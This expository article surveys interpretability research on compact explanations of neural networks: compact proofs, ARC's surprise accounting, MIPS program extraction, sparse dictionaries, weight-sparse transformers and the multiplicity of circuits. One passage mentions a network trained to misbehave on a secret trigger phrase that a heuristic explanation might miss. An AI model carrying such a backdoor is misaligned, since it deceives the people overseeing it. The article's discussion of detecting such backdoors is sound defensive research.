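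The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of how the network works. The "cubic" proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. For any input, the program checks simpler inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. There are only 87,360 ways to choose the three numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that larger numbers receive more attention. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

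| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified weight tables | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The cubic proof is four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of sixteen lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points.

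Accounting for how parts of the network vary together can improve a guarantee without making the proof much longer. Suppose one part adds between 0 and 10 to an answer's score and another always subtracts whatever the first added. The total is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for a total as low as −10. Correcting for this kind of mistake raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, with a proof of about the same length. The guarantees also tended to be better for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern described above, so a more faithful explanation tends to give a better proof.

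However, this test compares an explanation with the network's behaviour, not with its weights. Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers are still needed to describe the behaviour fully, given everything that a proof assumes. The count is about a billion for brute force, which needs 64 output scores for each input, and about 8,000 for the sub-cubic proof. The network has 8,320 weights, so the explanation is far shorter than a table of the network's behaviour but about as long as the weights. The proof has to be longer than the weights because its program reads them. A compact proof is therefore good evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that a short law could replace the weights.

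*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to score explanations of how a network works, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

### Why noise makes proofs long

The simple account of attention leaves small errors with no known pattern. Calculating their combined effect exactly in a proof takes many operations, but assuming the worst case instead weakens the guarantee.

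In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from one network's matrices and found that what remained changed the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the remainder can't make a smaller number score higher than a larger one.

Proving this with little computation is much harder. A standard method uses the largest factor by which multiplying by a table can lengthen a list of numbers. For the leftover part as a whole, this method gives a bound of 10.7, which is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. For the four tables separately, it gives factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and a bound of about 43. A proof that uses the larger bound must allow that the network might prefer a number six below the largest.

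The bounds are loose because they assume all the errors add up in the same direction. If 10,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically around 1, but it could be 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a network don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse with more layers, even for a network whose main mechanism is simple.

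### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund this work, responded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks because they must cover every interaction between parts, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no structure is especially hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone expects it because the digits look random.

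ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume no structure except where someone has pointed it out. They give a best guess instead of a guarantee, and new evidence can overturn it. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, drafted such an explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, and comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

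To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting, which resembles description length:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the coincidences described in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 2^256, which is a surprise of 256 bits.

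The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time when its inputs are random. Stating this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits. The two halves of the circuit that feed into the last gate have NOT gates in a matching pattern. Describing this pattern takes another 15 bits and raises the estimated chance of "true" only to 78.125 per cent. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Stating this takes seven bits and completes the explanation, because the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always true.

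| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also match | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The matching NOT gates save less than a tenth of a bit by themselves, but the final explanation depends on them, so an automatic search that kept only large improvements would not have found it.

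The example also shows that a network can have a short explanation for one property even if it has no short description overall. ARC chose the gates in one half at random, so those choices can't be compressed much. The explanation can leave them out because the output would be "true" whatever they were. A language model full of incompressible facts might likewise have a short explanation for some property that matters to its users, such as never revealing a password.

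Under surprise accounting, a lookup table also counts as an explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The method therefore allows for the minimum length that stored facts set for any complete description.

The main risk is that a heuristic explanation treats undiscovered structure as noise. If someone had trained a network to misbehave whenever its input contained a secret phrase, an explanation that missed the responsible weights would wrongly predict good behaviour. ARC expects that detecting such cases will require searching for the explanation alongside training, and it was still designing algorithms for this when it published the proposal.

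### Turning networks into programs

A more direct test of compactness is to replace a network with a short program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal memory after each. Their method, MIPS, first searches for a very small network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the function the network computes, looks for whole numbers or bits in the network's memory, and searches for short formulas that describe how those values change.

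Suppose a network's memory holds a single number that is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The network is then effectively storing the whole number k.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the memory states formed four tight clusters, which can represent two bits. MIPS worked out that one bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. If b is the carry, and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, its program computes

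new digit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The program uses the addition method taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. This is much easier to prove for the program than directly from a network's weights.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw input-output examples but no network, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS also recovered programs for three of four tasks derived from Newton's laws of motion, including one with a spring, but failed on the one with a magnetic field.

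These figures don't show how often trained networks in general have short programs. The researchers excluded every task their networks hadn't learned perfectly and selected the smallest networks they could find. Thirteen of the 32 successes only involved repeating an earlier item or adding up the last few items. MIPS extracted a program for addition modulo 3, but not for any modulus from 4 to 8.

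A failure by MIPS doesn't prove that the network lacks a short program, either. In some cases, noise in the memory put a few wrong entries in the table of memory updates, and the search for an exact formula failed even though a person could see the rule. MIPS also failed on networks that used continuous quantities, which it can't represent, such as those that reported the most common number in a list. The researchers suggested fixes for both problems and named transformers as a next step.

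### The error that feature dictionaries leave

For language models, researchers more often start with a sparse dictionary, which describes a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features. The autoencoder trained on the weather model GraphCast produced the same kind of description.

Such a sum doesn't match the original exactly, so a full description has to include the error. For GraphCast's dictionary, naming 32 of the 4,096 features takes about 266 bits, and giving their strengths at sixteen bits each takes another 512. The total of 778 bits is about a tenth of the 8,192 needed for the 512 original numbers, but it leaves out the error. Suppose the features account for 90 per cent of the variation, and the numbers and errors roughly follow bell curves. Writing down each error to the original precision then takes only ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7, fewer bits than writing down the original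 number. Over 512 numbers, that saves about 850 bits, barely more than the 778 used for the features. If the features accounted for 99 per cent, the saving would be about 1,700 bits.

The error may not matter if later layers don't use it. Researchers can check by running the model on the dictionary's approximation and measuring how much its predictions get worse. The share of variation explained isn't enough to tell, because a small part of the variation may be important to the answer.

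*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) raises the broader objection that existing methods make circuits readable by leaving complex computations inside units that researchers only partly understand. A circuit with few features can then look simple because most of the computation is hidden inside those features, and the circuit may partly reflect the researchers' choice of units.

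### Training a network to have few connections

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A billion ordinary weights take 16 billion bits at 16 bits each. If only a million are nonzero, their positions and values take about 27 million bits, nearly 600 times fewer.

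The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the model depends on it.

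One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where its sign determines the answer.

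Another circuit, with only seven nodes and four connections, determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough. A long nested list can therefore look like a short simple one, because two opening brackets in ten tokens give the same average as one in five. When tested, the complete model did fail on longer lists, as this predicts, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

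A compact law should provide explanations like these, because they let someone predict new behaviour from a few connections. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The tasks are also much narrower than writing a program.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its predictions worse if the total number of weights stays fixed. A larger model can partly make up for this, but sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

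Training can therefore produce a more compact mechanism when engineers train for one, but the 16-fold difference suggests that ordinary networks spread the same behaviour over many more connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this distinction, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations and that the same isn't true of ordinary models.

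An ordinary network could still have a sparse description in other variables. According to the superposition hypothesis, it approximates a much larger network with few connections, packed into fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues began to test this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal numbers and those of an existing ordinary model. If researchers can swap parts of the two models without changing the output, the sparse circuits may explain the ordinary model as well. The results so far are preliminary. Both kinds of model are weak on long lists, which also suggests that both average over brackets, though different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

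### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a short explanation that fits perfectly may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

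The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons' activity always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. They found another 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Most of the explanations are incompatible because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

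Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers had two neurons each, the median network had 38 explanations by the first method and eight by the second. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that fitted perfectly.

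Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. A description-length test also can't choose among explanations of the same length. Selecting one of the XOR network's 45,702 explanations takes about 15.5 bits, compared with four bits to list the answers.

This doesn't make compact laws impossible, because a system needs only one short description to be compact. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two standard formulations that make the same predictions but describe the world differently. But the result is a problem for any claim to have found the mechanism that a network really uses. Here, incompatible algorithms fit the same set of weights, whereas in the networks that added on circles, different training runs produced different algorithms.

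Stricter tests might exclude many of the explanations. A circuit that works when the rest of the network is absent may contribute little when the whole network runs. A compact proof has to reflect this difference because it must account for every part the explanation leaves out. Networks that perform many tasks may also have less spare capacity for alternative circuits, but Méloux and colleagues say this would need to be demonstrated for large models.

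### Making description length the goal

A paper from May 2026 combines these concerns in a single measure. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, describe a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires. They define the length of its explanation as

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how the parts connect. The second adds up the bits needed to specify what each distinct part computes, and the third is the length of an explanation of the parts in terms people understand. The total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation.

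The sum counts each distinct part once, so repetition shortens an explanation in the same way that symmetry shortens a physical law. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts, each of which takes 200 bits to specify and 20 bits to connect. If the parts all differ, the first two terms come to 220,000 bits. If the parts are identical, those terms come to 20,200 bits.

An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that someone who has only the explanation of a part can reconstruct what the part does to within a chosen tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues argue that a person who understands every part and the wiring can work out the behaviour of the whole. This is certain if each explanation matches its part exactly, but if the explanations are approximate, their errors may build up across many parts. The same problem weakened the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

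The goal is to reorganise a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. A reorganisation that saves 10,000 bits on wiring and parts is worthwhile if the new parts take 2,000 extra bits to explain, but not if they take 12,000. A computer can estimate the bits needed to describe the wiring and the parts, but the bits needed to explain the parts depend on what a particular reader already knows.

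Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that any reorganisation that shortens the description under such a code never lengthens the full explanation. This assumes that the code ranks structures in the same order as people would, which nobody has established for the inside of a large network. They acknowledge that compression will fail if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation.

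They also rely on compositional sparsity to keep the wiring manageable, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation, because the small parts may all be different.

The paper offers definitions and theorems and leaves automated reorganisation to future work. To test the proposal on a large language model, researchers would need to calculate faithfulness and complexity efficiently enough to improve both by training. Gauderis and colleagues think tensor networks, which represent a large table of numbers as a product of smaller ones, could make this possible. They also want a model of the reader that accounts for a person's very limited computing power, because standard description length assumes that power is unlimited.
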